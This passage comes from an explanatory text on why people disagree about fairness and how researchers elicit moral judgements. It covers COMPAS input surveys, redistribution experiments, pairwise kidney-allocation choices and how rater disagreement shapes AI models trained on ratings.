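- whether the thing it describes can result from belonging to such a group.

The respondents were 196 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 380 members of a survey panel that roughly matched the US census. Nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the use of current charges, but they disagreed about most of the rest.

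| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Neutral | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 7% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 9% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 7% | 64% |
| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 8% | 71% |

Respondents disagreed about the properties too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues scored consensus from 0, when ratings are spread evenly over the scale, to 1, when everybody gives the same rating. The two properties that concern protected groups scored below 0.2 for all ten kinds of information. The other properties to do with cause and control never reached 0.5, while relevance, reliability and privacy did for at least some kinds. A low score doesn't always mean that people hold opposite views, because the score ignores the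 order of the ratings. A group divided between 6 and 7 scores the same as one divided between 1 and 7.

The researchers then tried to predict each verdict from the same person's property ratings, using one rule for everybody:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fair})}{P(\text{unfair})} = c + \sum_{k=1}^{8}\beta_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the person's rating of property $k$, and $\beta_k$ is its weight in the rule. They fitted the rule to half the judgements and tested it on the other half, counting neutral verdicts as fair. It predicted 88% of the verdicts correctly for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. It was right at least 80% of the time for more than 85% of the Mechanical Turk workers.

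Some of that accuracy comes from general agreement that some kinds of information are more acceptable than others, not from explaining disagreement. Always guessing the majority's view of each kind would correctly predict about 72% of the Mechanical Turk workers' verdicts. Knowing how each person rated the properties still cuts the errors substantially, from 28% to 12%. About half of the remaining errors involve verdicts of 3 or 4, near the middle of the scale, although only 17% of all verdicts fall there.

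The same rule applies to everyone, so it can predict different verdicts for two people only if they rated the properties differently. When the researchers applied it to respondents' ratings, the predicted verdicts were most divided over much the same kinds of information as the respondents' actual verdicts. The researchers conclude that people reason from the properties to a verdict in a similar way, and disagree mainly about the properties.

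### Does the predictor reveal a shared standard?

The conclusion depends heavily on one property, relevance. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for causing a breach of bail and 1.18 for personal control. Someone with a 50% chance of giving a "fair" verdict when they rate relevance at 4 would have a 14% chance if they rated it at 2 and an 86% chance if they rated it at 6. The same change from 2 to 6 in their rating for causing a breach would raise the chance only from 38% to 62%.

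But relevance is only partly a factual matter. One respondent may call school grades relevant because they seem to predict who will breach bail, which is a belief about the facts. Another may call them irrelevant because it seems wrong to jail anyone over their grades, so that rating already contains a moral standard. If many respondents reasoned like the second, the rule partly predicts one moral judgement from another. Fitting the rule again without relevance would show how well it predicts judgements from the more factual properties alone.

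Respondents may also have reached a verdict first and then rated the properties to fit it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked for this by asking a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness. This group's ratings were spread in almost the same way, so the fairness question seems to have had little influence. But people can form a view about a bail decision without being asked for one, and both groups may have done so.

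People who disagree may see the case differently, since verdicts can affect how people see the facts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) discusses experiments in which people began with mixed views of the evidence and came to see it as supporting the verdict they were moving towards. Those experiments involved complicated cases such as criminal trials, so the effect could be weaker for a single question about grades.

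A minority may also follow a different rule from the common one, though the 85% figure gives little sign of this. If the common rule had an independent 88% chance of predicting each of a person's ten verdicts, it would get at least eight right for about 89% of people. But a minority could be hard to detect with only ten verdicts per person, because different rules often lead to the same verdict. For example, someone who cares only about relevance and someone who cares only about personal control could both accept the use of past parole violations and object to the use of neighbourhood crime.

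Ratings of harm to protected groups had no significant effect on verdicts across all respondents, but a few respondents may have found that harm decisive while most ignored it. A hierarchical model with separate weights for each respondent would have tested this better.

The survey contains some evidence that the rule varies between groups. Given the same property ratings, the odds of a "fair" verdict were 1.54 times as high for panel members as for Mechanical Turk workers, enough to raise a 50% chance to 61%. Panel members may have had more lenient standards, or may just have tended to agree with statements. All the respondents were American, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expect the rule to depend on a society's norms.

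### How people with the same ideal can disagree

A stronger test would give some people more facts about a case than others, and compare how much people disagree within each group. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden did this in *Fairness and limited information* (2022), with 425 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics. As impartial spectators, the students divided the earnings of ten pairs of online workers. Each worker had earned one point for every correct answer in an encryption task, plus or minus a random number. Some students, chosen at random, saw each worker's performance and random number, while the others saw only the total earnings.

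Students who saw only the earnings also knew how performance and luck varied among the workers, so they could estimate each worker's performance:

$$\hat{p}_i = \mu + \rho\,(x_i - \mu)$$

Here $x_i$ is the worker's earnings, $\mu$ is the average performance and $\rho$ is the weight the student gives to the earnings. This is the shrinkage formula again, and the correct weight in the experiment was about 0.56. Some people give the earnings no weight and assume everyone performed equally well, while others give them full weight and ignore luck.

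Suppose the average performance is 70 points, and two workers earned 90 and 50. Three students all believe in dividing the 140 points in proportion to performance.

| How the student reads the earnings | Weight | Estimated performance | Division | Ideal that the division suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 70 and 70 | 70 and 70 | Egalitarian |
| Allows correctly for luck | 0.56 | 81 and 59 | 81 and 59 | Something in between |
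| Takes them at face value | 1 | 90 and 50 | 90 and 50 | Libertarian |

The results fitted this account. A large majority of the students with full information divided the points by performance. The students who saw only the earnings disagreed considerably, and those who gave the earnings more weight left more inequality. Because the students were randomly assigned to see the full facts or only the earnings, this is better evidence than a survey could give that people with the same ideal can disagree because they see a case differently. The students guessed the workers' performance only after dividing the points, so they could have chosen guesses that matched their divisions, but the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

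Information can also create disagreement. A meritocrat who doesn't know who worked harder may divide the money equally, as an egalitarian would, and the two will disagree only once they find out.

### Beliefs about why some people are rich

Outside an experiment, people cannot see how much of someone's income came from luck, so the 60-country study also asked them why the rich in their country are richer than the poor. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report that people on average slightly disagreed that hard work and ability were main reasons. Family opportunities ranked highest among the reasons, both in OECD countries and elsewhere.

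These beliefs matter most to meritocrats. A meritocrat who thinks the rich mainly had help from their parents has a reason to support higher taxes on them, while one who thinks they worked harder has a reason to object. A strict egalitarian or a libertarian would not need to know how the rich got their money. People with different ideals can also support the same policy, since an egalitarian and a meritocrat who thinks the rich were lucky could both vote for the tax.

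As mentioned earlier, people's beliefs about wealth and poverty were related to their policy views but not to their choices as spectators. That makes sense if beliefs and fairness ideals are separate. Spectators were told how the inequality between the two workers had arisen, so they didn't need to rely on their beliefs about society. When people are asked about government policy, they have to fill in the causes of inequality themselves. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and colleagues conclude that both fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality help explain policy attitudes and how much governments redistribute.

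Better information might therefore reduce disagreement over taxes, but people may resist it. Richer and better-educated people were less inclined to think that the rich got ahead by being more selfish. The 2022 review suggests that this reflects self-serving bias, since it is pleasant to believe that one's own success was deserved. But the belief that the rich got ahead through selfishness is also more common in countries that score worse on measures of corruption, so bias doesn't fully explain who holds it.

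Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis*, found more support for redistribution where people attribute wealth to selfishness. They also found that opinion on whether selfishness explains wealth is highly polarised in many countries. The belief may lead people to support redistribution, or people who already support it may find the belief convenient.

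### Asking about facts or asking about a rule

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether it is possible to collect people's readings of the facts first and apply a rule afterwards. They used photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and comments from online forums, and wrote a simple rule for each of these four settings. Under the dog rule, for example, a dog was unsuitable for an apartment building if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

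A dog, meal, outfit or comment broke the rule if it had any of the three features. Raters in the descriptive group said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers then applied the rule. Raters in the normative group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two procedures should therefore give the same result. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

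The share of raters whose answers implied a violation differed between the two groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. The descriptive group's answers usually implied more violations. For meals, the two groups' judgements differed significantly on 38% of all items and on 63% of items whose features were in dispute.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. They told another group of descriptive raters what setting the items were for, such as an office or a small indoor space, but a significant gap remained. The order in which people judged the violation and the features also made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that raters give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could harm somebody.

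A simple model of a careful rater shows how this could work. Let $q$ be the probability, in the rater's opinion, that a dog counts as large. To keep the expected cost of mistakes low, the rater should say yes when

$$q > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of wrongly saying yes and $c_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of wrongly saying no. Suppose the rater puts the probability at 60%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the rater calls the dog large. If wrongly banning a dog seems twice as bad as wrongly admitting one, the threshold is 67%, and the rater finds no violation. The rater's opinion of the dog hasn't changed.

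This complicates a proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to establish the properties of each kind of information from objective data, then use people's common rule to reach verdicts that most would accept. But a rule fitted to people's own property ratings may give different verdicts when the properties come from another source, because those ratings may already include some benefit of the doubt.

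AI models trained on the two sets of answers differed in the same way. Balagopalan and colleagues tested them on new items, taking the normative group's judgements as correct. Models trained on the descriptive answers were less accurate and found more violations where people had found none. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would if 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted. For comments, changing to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while changing to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. However, these results varied a lot between training runs, and the difference was not significant in every test.

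The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose items that arguably had at least one of the features. All the raters were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada, and other people might be less lenient, or lenient about different things.

### Which disagreements could information resolve?

Information is most likely to reduce disagreement when people share a rule but disagree about something that can be measured. In the Norwegian experiment, the students who saw each worker's performance mostly agreed, while those who saw only the earnings did not. Evidence on whether school grades predict breaches of bail might narrow the disagreement over COMPAS, at least among people who call grades irrelevant because they think grades don't predict breaches.

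More information is much less likely to help when people know the facts and still disagree. In the experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Americans and Norwegians had complete information about the source of inequality and the cost of reducing it, yet their fairness views differed significantly. Some participants may have misread the task or made a mistake, but it is hard to see what further fact would persuade a libertarian to take money from a lottery winner.

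Many disagreements are partly about standards and partly about the facts of the case. Almås and colleagues point out that people may accept higher pay for education but differ over whether to discount the advantage of having educated parents. Data can show how large that advantage is, but not whether it makes the higher pay unfair. Similarly, a clearer photograph might settle whether a dog is large, but not how sure a landlord should be before banning it.

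Ana's employer could find out which kind of disagreement Rosa and Samir have by timing the two machines. If the machines turn out to be equally fast and Rosa changes her figure to £60, she and Samir had the same standard all along. If she stays at £50, learning more about the machines is unlikely to make them agree.

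## What can a person's choices between two options fail to reveal?

Rosa may have views about fairness that no question about a single bonus could reveal. Suppose the warehouse has ten equally unpleasant late shifts to fill this month, and each must go to either Ana's team or Ben's. Rosa thinks each team should work five. If someone asks her which team should work late on the 3rd, she can't say, because it depends on who works the other nine shifts.

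Researchers often try to learn people's moral views by asking them to choose between two options in a single case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that choices in single cases contain all the evidence about how a person wants a rule to behave, and the second is that people can always choose. Both can fail if people have what Flanigan and Si call *internal pluralism*, meaning that one person judges a rule by several standards, or *priorities*, and takes each seriously.

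### Priorities that span many cases

Rosa's priority applies to the whole schedule. If $n$ of the ten shifts go to Ana's team, a simple way to score the schedule is

$$u = -(n-5)^2$$

which is highest when each team works five. Now suppose that $k$ of the other nine shifts go to Ana's team. Giving her team the remaining shift, instead of giving it to Ben's, changes the score by

$$-(k+1-5)^2 + (k-5)^2 = 9 - 2k$$

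If $k$ is 2, the change is +5, so Rosa would choose Ana's team. If $k$ is 7, the change is −5, and she would choose Ben's. Every arrangement of the other nine shifts has a mirror image, with the teams swapped, that favours the opposite answer just as strongly. If Rosa gives each arrangement the same weight as its mirror image, the evidence cancels out.

If she has to answer anyway, she might pick each team about half the time. A Bradley–Terry model would then give both options the same score in all ten cases, as it would for someone who didn't care who worked late. A schedule that gives Ben's team all ten shifts fits those scores as well as an even split does. Only 252 of the 1,024 schedules are even, so a system that picked one at random would choose a fair schedule about a quarter of the time.

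Rosa could use her ten answers to give each team five shifts. That would work if her answers set the schedule, but researchers usually want a rule for new cases, and nothing distinguishes the shifts she gave Ana's team from those she gave Ben's. She could also guess who works on the other days. If she assumed that Ana's team works most of them, she would answer "Ben's team" every time, and the researchers would conclude that she wants Ben's team to work all ten.

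Tossing a coin for each shift would divide the shifts roughly evenly over many months. Flanigan and Si consider only rules that always decide the same case in the same way, and people may also expect this of a rule about kidneys.

Other moral priorities span several cases. Someone might want nobody to receive too little in the long run, or want two patients who differ only in race to get the same decision. A person asked about one of those patients can't see what happened to the other. The problem is less serious when people can divide the good, as the spectators could with the workers' $6, because they can then express a belief in equal shares in a single case.

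### When comparisons can't identify a priority

To state the general result, let $F$ be a rule that decides every case, and let $F_{x \to A}$ be the same rule except that it chooses option A in case $x$. For a priority with score $u$, the argument for choosing A over B in that case is

$$\Delta^F = u(F_{x \to A}) - u(F_{x \to B})$$

A priority is *perfectly separable* if this difference is the same whatever the rule does in other cases. "Save the larger group" is an example. A priority is *perfectly inseparable* if the difference is some amount $\delta$ for half of the possible rules and $-\delta$ for the other half, in every case.

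Flanigan and Si prove that removing a perfectly inseparable priority from a person's values would affect their answer probabilities only through the general level of noise. The answers are therefore compatible with any weight on that priority below 100%, including zero. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does knowing in advance that the person might hold such a priority. If the person's other priorities are separable, a standard learning method will fit the answers perfectly and leave the inseparable one out.

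(In the example of the late shifts, the differences vary in size, so Rosa's priority doesn't meet the strict definition. But they cancel in matching pairs, so the same proof works.)

Choices between two options can fail to reveal how much a person values evenness across cases, and a method that learns from them can then produce a rule the person would hate. Suppose someone has two identical goods and decides separately whether each goes to a relative or a stranger. Evenness has 90% of the weight in this person's values and helping family has 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, giving one good to each scores 0.95, and giving both to the relative scores 0.10. But when each good is considered alone, both choices are equally uneven, so only the family priority affects the answer. The person favours the relative both times, and the method learns to give the relative everything.

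Priorities that don't cancel exactly can also mislead. Suppose Ben's team is larger, and Rosa thinks it should work six of the ten shifts. If she averages over all arrangements of the other nine, she will slightly prefer Ben's team for each shift. A rule that follows her preference every time would give Ben's team all ten. Flanigan and Si prove a version of this with two cases. They also point out that such priorities can make a person's answers look inconsistent, because no set of scores for single cases would reproduce them.

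The proofs don't show how often this happens. Exact cancellation requires a very symmetrical set of cases, and Flanigan and Si don't measure how many people hold such priorities. They also assume that people treat all possible rules for the other cases alike, but real people may have the current system in mind. In practice, people's answers probably reflect these priorities in a distorted form more often than not at all.

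### Answers without a decision

Even when every priority applies to single cases, two strong ones can conflict. Flanigan and Si use the example of a runaway trolley that will kill either someone's mother or 1,000 strangers. A person forced to choose would give an answer, but it might not express a settled view about which outcome is worse.

To represent this, they add up the evidence for each option separately. Let $s_A$ be the weighted evidence for option A and $s_B$ the weighted evidence for option B. A person is

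- *indifferent* if the total, $s_A + s_B$, is below some threshold
- *conflicted* if the total is high enough but the gap, $|s_A - s_B|$, is less than a certain fraction of it
- decided otherwise.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap. The invented comparisons below, with the threshold and the fraction both set to 0.25, show how much this leaves out.

| Two kidney patients | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | State | Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A |
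|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has children, B would live much longer | 0.45 | 0.40 | Conflicted | 62% |
| Almost identical | 0.05 | 0 | Indifferent | 62% |
| A has children, B has waited slightly longer | 0.45 | 0.05 | Decided | 98% |

The model treats an agonising choice and a trivial one the same way. Flanigan and Si show that the model is the special case of their theory in which all priorities are perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero.

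An earlier paper, *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), proposed several models of why people can't choose. These models start with a score for each option, whereas Flanigan and Si trace indecision to competing priorities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* adapts the models into plain answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, or they are too similar to choose between. When the answers included a coin toss, people chose it in a wider range of cases than language models did. According to Flanigan and Si, participants in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney experiments also often chose an indecision option when they had one.

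People also express indecision in words. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 Americans explained aloud how they would choose between kidney patients. In one comparison, patient A had a dependant and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain twenty. One participant chose patient A and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset of choices would record only a vote for patient A.

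Flanigan and Si searched the 20 transcripts for signs of indecision and found at least one in 18. Eight transcripts had signs in two or more of the three comparisons. Their criteria were broad, however, and included phrases such as "I guess", which some people use when they are quite sure. Keswani and colleagues themselves counted only six participants who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. They had deliberately chosen difficult comparisons, so neither count shows how often people are undecided in ordinary cases.

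### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si estimated the damage by simulating 40 people, each with different weights on five features. A learning program estimated those weights from the people's forced choices between candidates. The program assumed that everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people who were conflicted or indifferent chose in one of three other ways.

The program then used its estimated weights to choose from sets of five candidates. The table shows how much value its choices lost, measured by the person's true weights. The average loss is given as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst loss as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

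| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Uses the most important feature that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate who is more like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so a system that learns from forced answers might still make good choices most of the time. But the estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. When people fell back on their most important feature, the program overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs. These errors could seriously mislead someone who wants to know how much people value a patient's dependants, not just predict their next choice.

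Letting people say they can't decide would avoid these distortions and can also speed up learning. Suppose two patients differ only in dependants and years of life, each by the maximum amount, with each patient ahead on one feature. Suppose also that a person's weights on these two features add up to 1. If answers are noise-free, a forced choice of the patient with dependants shows only that the weight on dependants is above 0.5. If the person could also say they were torn, and the fraction for conflict is again 0.25, that answer would mean the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. A firm choice of the patient with dependants would mean it is above 0.625.

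In another simulation, the threshold and the fraction were both 0.4, so people were undecided more often. The error in the weights is on a scale from 0 to 2.

| What the program learns from | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
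| Choices only, ignoring questions that people couldn't answer | 0.34 | 1.8% |

Reports of indecision helped even when the forced answers were as good as the standard model assumes. Ignoring unanswered questions gave the worst results, partly because those are the questions where the two options are closest. A single "can't decide" option was enough, because asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

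The gains could be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, but real participants might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. The program also picked each question to be as informative as possible. Flanigan and Si note that reports of indecision might be rarer or less useful in a survey with random questions.

### How people explain their choices

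The simulated people used weighted sums whenever they could decide, but the interviews suggest that real people often decide in other ways. Keswani and colleagues asked participants which features of a patient should matter, then asked them to talk through three comparisons.

Four participants gave each patient points. One of them counted three advantages for patient A and two for patient B, then gave extra weight to dependants and years of life. Eight others decided at least one hard comparison by a single feature, though not all by the same one. In the comparison between ten years with a dependant and twenty without, one participant was stuck and decided by years of life, which favoured patient B. Another thought the positives and negatives cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list, which favoured patient A.

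Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. Four counted waiting time only when it was between about five and ten years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two others counted dependants only if the children were likely to be young.

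Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their reasons. One had said that the hours a patient could work should be irrelevant, but then treated them as a sign of quality of life. (The retests of kidney choices described earlier measured how often people change their answers, but not what they were thinking at the time.)

A linear model such as Kim and colleagues', which adds up weighted features, comes close to the points system but has more trouble with thresholds. If a first dependant adds 2 to a patient's score, a second must add another 2, although for some participants a second adds nothing. A researcher who knew this could replace the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature for having any, and the model could then represent the threshold. The researcher could also add a feature for young dependants. The interviews are useful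 partly because they show which features a model needs.

Some rules can't be expressed by any system of scores. One participant put years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and take three invented patients.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 10 | 2 |
| Yasmin | 14 | 1 |
| Zoe | 18 | 0 |

Suppose a person gives a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the difference is small, in which case the patient with more dependants gets it. Xavier and Yasmin would gain a similar number of years, so the person chooses Xavier, who has more dependants. The person chooses Yasmin over Zoe for the same reason, but chooses Zoe over Xavier because she would gain eight more years than he would. No set of scores can put Xavier above Yasmin, Yasmin above Zoe and Zoe above Xavier.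 If the person answered each comparison the same number of times, a Bradley–Terry model would give all three patients the same score, and so a 50% chance of being chosen in each comparison, even though the person followed the rule every time.

Flanigan and Si mention several recent models that are meant to come closer to this kind of reasoning, including one by Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025). Some consider features in a strict order, and others transform each feature before a fixed rule compares the options. Such models could represent a threshold on dependants or waiting time, but they still evaluate one case at a time, so they wouldn't recover Rosa's view about the late shifts.

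The interviews are limited evidence of how people think, because people may invent reasons after choosing, and talking to an interviewer may make them more systematic than usual. With three comparisons per person, Keswani and colleagues couldn't test whether the rules people described would predict their other choices. When participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, many picked weighing up the features as the best match, which somewhat supports linear models. But participants could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

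### Where pairwise choices work well

Pairwise choices are cheap and quick to collect. Each interview cost at least $20 and covered only three comparisons, far fewer than a single session of the retest studies. When choosing between two options, people also don't have to explain their values or put a number on them, tasks that many interviewees found hard. Interviewing everyone whose views might matter would be impractical, so Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys rather than replacing the surveys.

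The choices can also be good enough to predict what people will do. In the easy kidney comparisons described earlier, people almost never changed their answers, so few of them were probably torn. A linear model that misdescribes how somebody thinks may still choose the same patient they would when most of the relevant features favour that patient. The small average losses in the simulations support using pairwise choices for routine decisions, if each priority applies to one case at a time and the model includes the right features.

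In hard cases, a researcher could ask other questions, such as how many years of life patient B would have to gain before the two patients seemed equally deserving. Keswani and colleagues suggest this as a way to find the point at which a person's decision would change, although earlier research has found that people's answers to such questions can be inconsistent with their choices.

For priorities that span cases, Flanigan and Si propose asking people in words how a rule should behave, then using the answers to interpret their choices. They haven't tested this, and translating words into formulas would be difficult. For example, "Save as many people as possible" could mean doing so in most cases or in every case, and the person may not have decided which. Flanigan and Si's proof also implies that a better interpretation of answers about single cases won't recover a perfectly inseparable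 priority, so some questions have to be about the rule as a whole.

Such questions can still offer two options. With only ten shifts, a manager could write out a few complete schedules, and Rosa could choose immediately between one that gives each team five shifts and one that gives all ten to Ben's team. A rule for allocating kidneys covers far too many possible cases to write out, so people would have to compare summaries, such as the share of kidneys that goes to each group of patients.

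## What happens to disagreement among raters when an AI system is trained on their ratings?

The developers of an AI system choose the raters, write the question, decide what to do with conflicting answers and train a model on the result. Disagreement can disappear at any of these steps, or later, if the finished system gives every user the same answer.

Suppose ten raters judge whether a comment is acceptable, and seven say yes. If the developers keep only the majority's answer, the model can't learn that three people objected. If they train it on all ten answers, it can. Training of this kind usually looks for the probability of a yes, $p$, that minimises the average loss

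$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The model has then learned how the raters split. But if the system always gives its most probable answer, every user will still read that the comment is acceptable.

### Judging pairs of comments

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied a fairness question in both raters' answers and the model trained on them. They used pairs of online comments, many of them offensive, in which a program had rewritten one comment to mention a different group. The first might be about Catholics, for example, and the second about women. Raters chose one of four views on how a content moderator should treat the pair: deleting only one comment would be unfair, deleting the first would be more justifiable, deleting the second would be more justifiable, or deleting either one alone would be justifiable.

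Most answers called for equal treatment, so the researchers combined the other three options into one. This already hides some disagreement, because someone who would delete only the comment about Catholics gets the same label as someone who would delete only the one about women.

The study had 1,000 raters, half from Amazon Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, a similar marketplace for research participants. The researchers merged the results from the two platforms because they were similar. Each rater judged 20 of the 1,500 pairs, and at least ten people judged each pair. Lerner and colleagues had picked the pairs that divided earlier raters most. In the typical pair, two randomly drawn answers differed about 56% of the time, compared with 20% in the older dataset.

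Raters gave their own view of each pair and guessed what the average American would say. The table compares the odds that members of two groups accept unequal treatment. A figure below 1 means the first group was more inclined to insist on equal treatment, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Groups compared | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
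| Aged 38 or over, under 38 | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| Independents, Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
| Republicans, Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| No high school diploma, university degree | 0.56* | 0.46* |
| High school diploma, university degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| White, non-White | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| LGBTQ+, not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 | 1.25* |
| Men, women | 1.01 | 0.97 |

(In their discussion, Lerner and colleagues describe the age difference in raters' own views the other way round, which contradicts their table.)

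The paper's abstract lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the gaps in fairness preferences, but those two gaps are significant only in raters' guesses about what the average American would answer. These guesses are factual beliefs about other people, so they aren't evidence that the groups want different things. LGBTQ+ raters gave the same answer for themselves and for the average American 73% of the time, compared with 90% for raters over 67. The LGBTQ+ raters may have felt further from the majority.

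Most of the gaps between groups in raters' own views are small. If people with degrees split 50–50 on a pair, odds of 0.79 mean that 44% of people with only a high school diploma would accept unequal treatment. The retest formula from earlier also applies to groups, so two people from different groups disagree more often than two from the same group by the square of the gap, or about a third of a percentage point here. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore within the groups. The table can't rule out larger gaps that go in opposite directions on different pairs and average out to a small one.

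The comments themselves mattered at least as much as most of the raters' characteristics. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 32% lower when a pair of comments differed by gender than when it differed by race.

### Models trained on one group's answers

Lerner and colleagues then trained separate models on the answers of different groups of raters, such as women, men and White raters. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The new data alone were too hard to learn from, so they added the older dataset. That dataset mostly recorded guesses about the average American, so the models learned to predict those guesses rather than the raters' own views.

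The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Models did not consistently do best on the group whose ratings they were trained on, although they should have if each group had a distinctive standard.

| Model trained on | Balanced accuracy for non-White raters | Balanced accuracy for White raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
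| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| All raters | 57.4% | 64.5% |

The model trained on White raters predicted both groups' answers more accurately. On a test set from all raters, models trained on different genders, races and age groups differed significantly in accuracy. The three political models scored almost the same, between 59.9% and 60.8%, even though independents had answered quite differently from Democrats. Lerner and colleagues suggest that how much data each group provided and how much its members agreed may explain some of these results, so a difference in accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in values.

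They also combined the group models into an ensemble that answers by majority vote, with one vote per model. This keeps large groups from dominating, as they do in a single model trained on everybody's answers with equal weight for each answer. The ensemble predicted the answers of eight of the nine groups significantly better than the single model did. When the researchers divided raters by gender, race, age and politics at once, the ensemble did significantly better for nine of the 24 combinations and significantly worse for none.

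Equal votes for groups may not explain the improvement, because an ensemble often beats a single model when its members' errors partly cancel out. To isolate the effect of the groups, the researchers would have needed a second ensemble of models trained on randomly chosen raters. The ensemble also widened the gap in balanced accuracy between White and non-White raters from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.0% to 68.4% for White raters and from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White raters.

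### Who rated, on what scale, and how the ratings were merged

Classifiers like these only predict ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, used ratings to change how chatbots write. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated them on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. They used a chatbot with no safety filter so that some responses would be objectionable.

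People who read the same response gave different ratings in 85% of cases, although this counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. The researchers report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages seem to refer to the odds of a higher rating, so the gaps on the five-point scale would be smaller.

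People within each group disagreed widely too. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning everyone agrees. For toxicity ratings, it was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups. A model trained on women's ratings therefore can't represent a single view of toxicity shared by women, because the women it learns from often disagree with each other.

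Ali and colleagues used the ratings to tune seven language models with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour better-rated responses without a separate reward model. They varied one choice at a time and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the tuned models' responses. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

| Choice | Training data that produced less toxicity | Training data that produced more toxicity | Difference in toxicity score |
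|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Women's ratings | Men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points | Two points | 0.044 |
| How ratings were merged | All ratings kept | Majority vote | 0.084 |
| How ratings were merged | All ratings kept | Average rating | 0.013 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models, while majority voting reduced it by 0.158. Using a majority vote instead of every rating therefore had more than twice the effect of replacing women's ratings with men's. The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers tuned models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, but GRPO reduced it by only 0.020.

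Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal that voting suppresses, but their other results suggest that using everybody's ratings helped more than keeping them separate. Averaging leaves one number per response, so it removes the disagreement as completely as voting does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Using one randomly chosen rating per response reduced toxicity by only 0.146. Since this method also leaves one label per response, the large gap between it and averaging probably reflects noise in individual ratings.

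Training only on responses that all raters scored identically reduced toxicity by just 0.039, possibly because there was too little data. If raters disagreed about 85% of responses, only about 260 of the 1,761 were left to learn from. The two-point scale also lost data, because it excluded neutral ratings.

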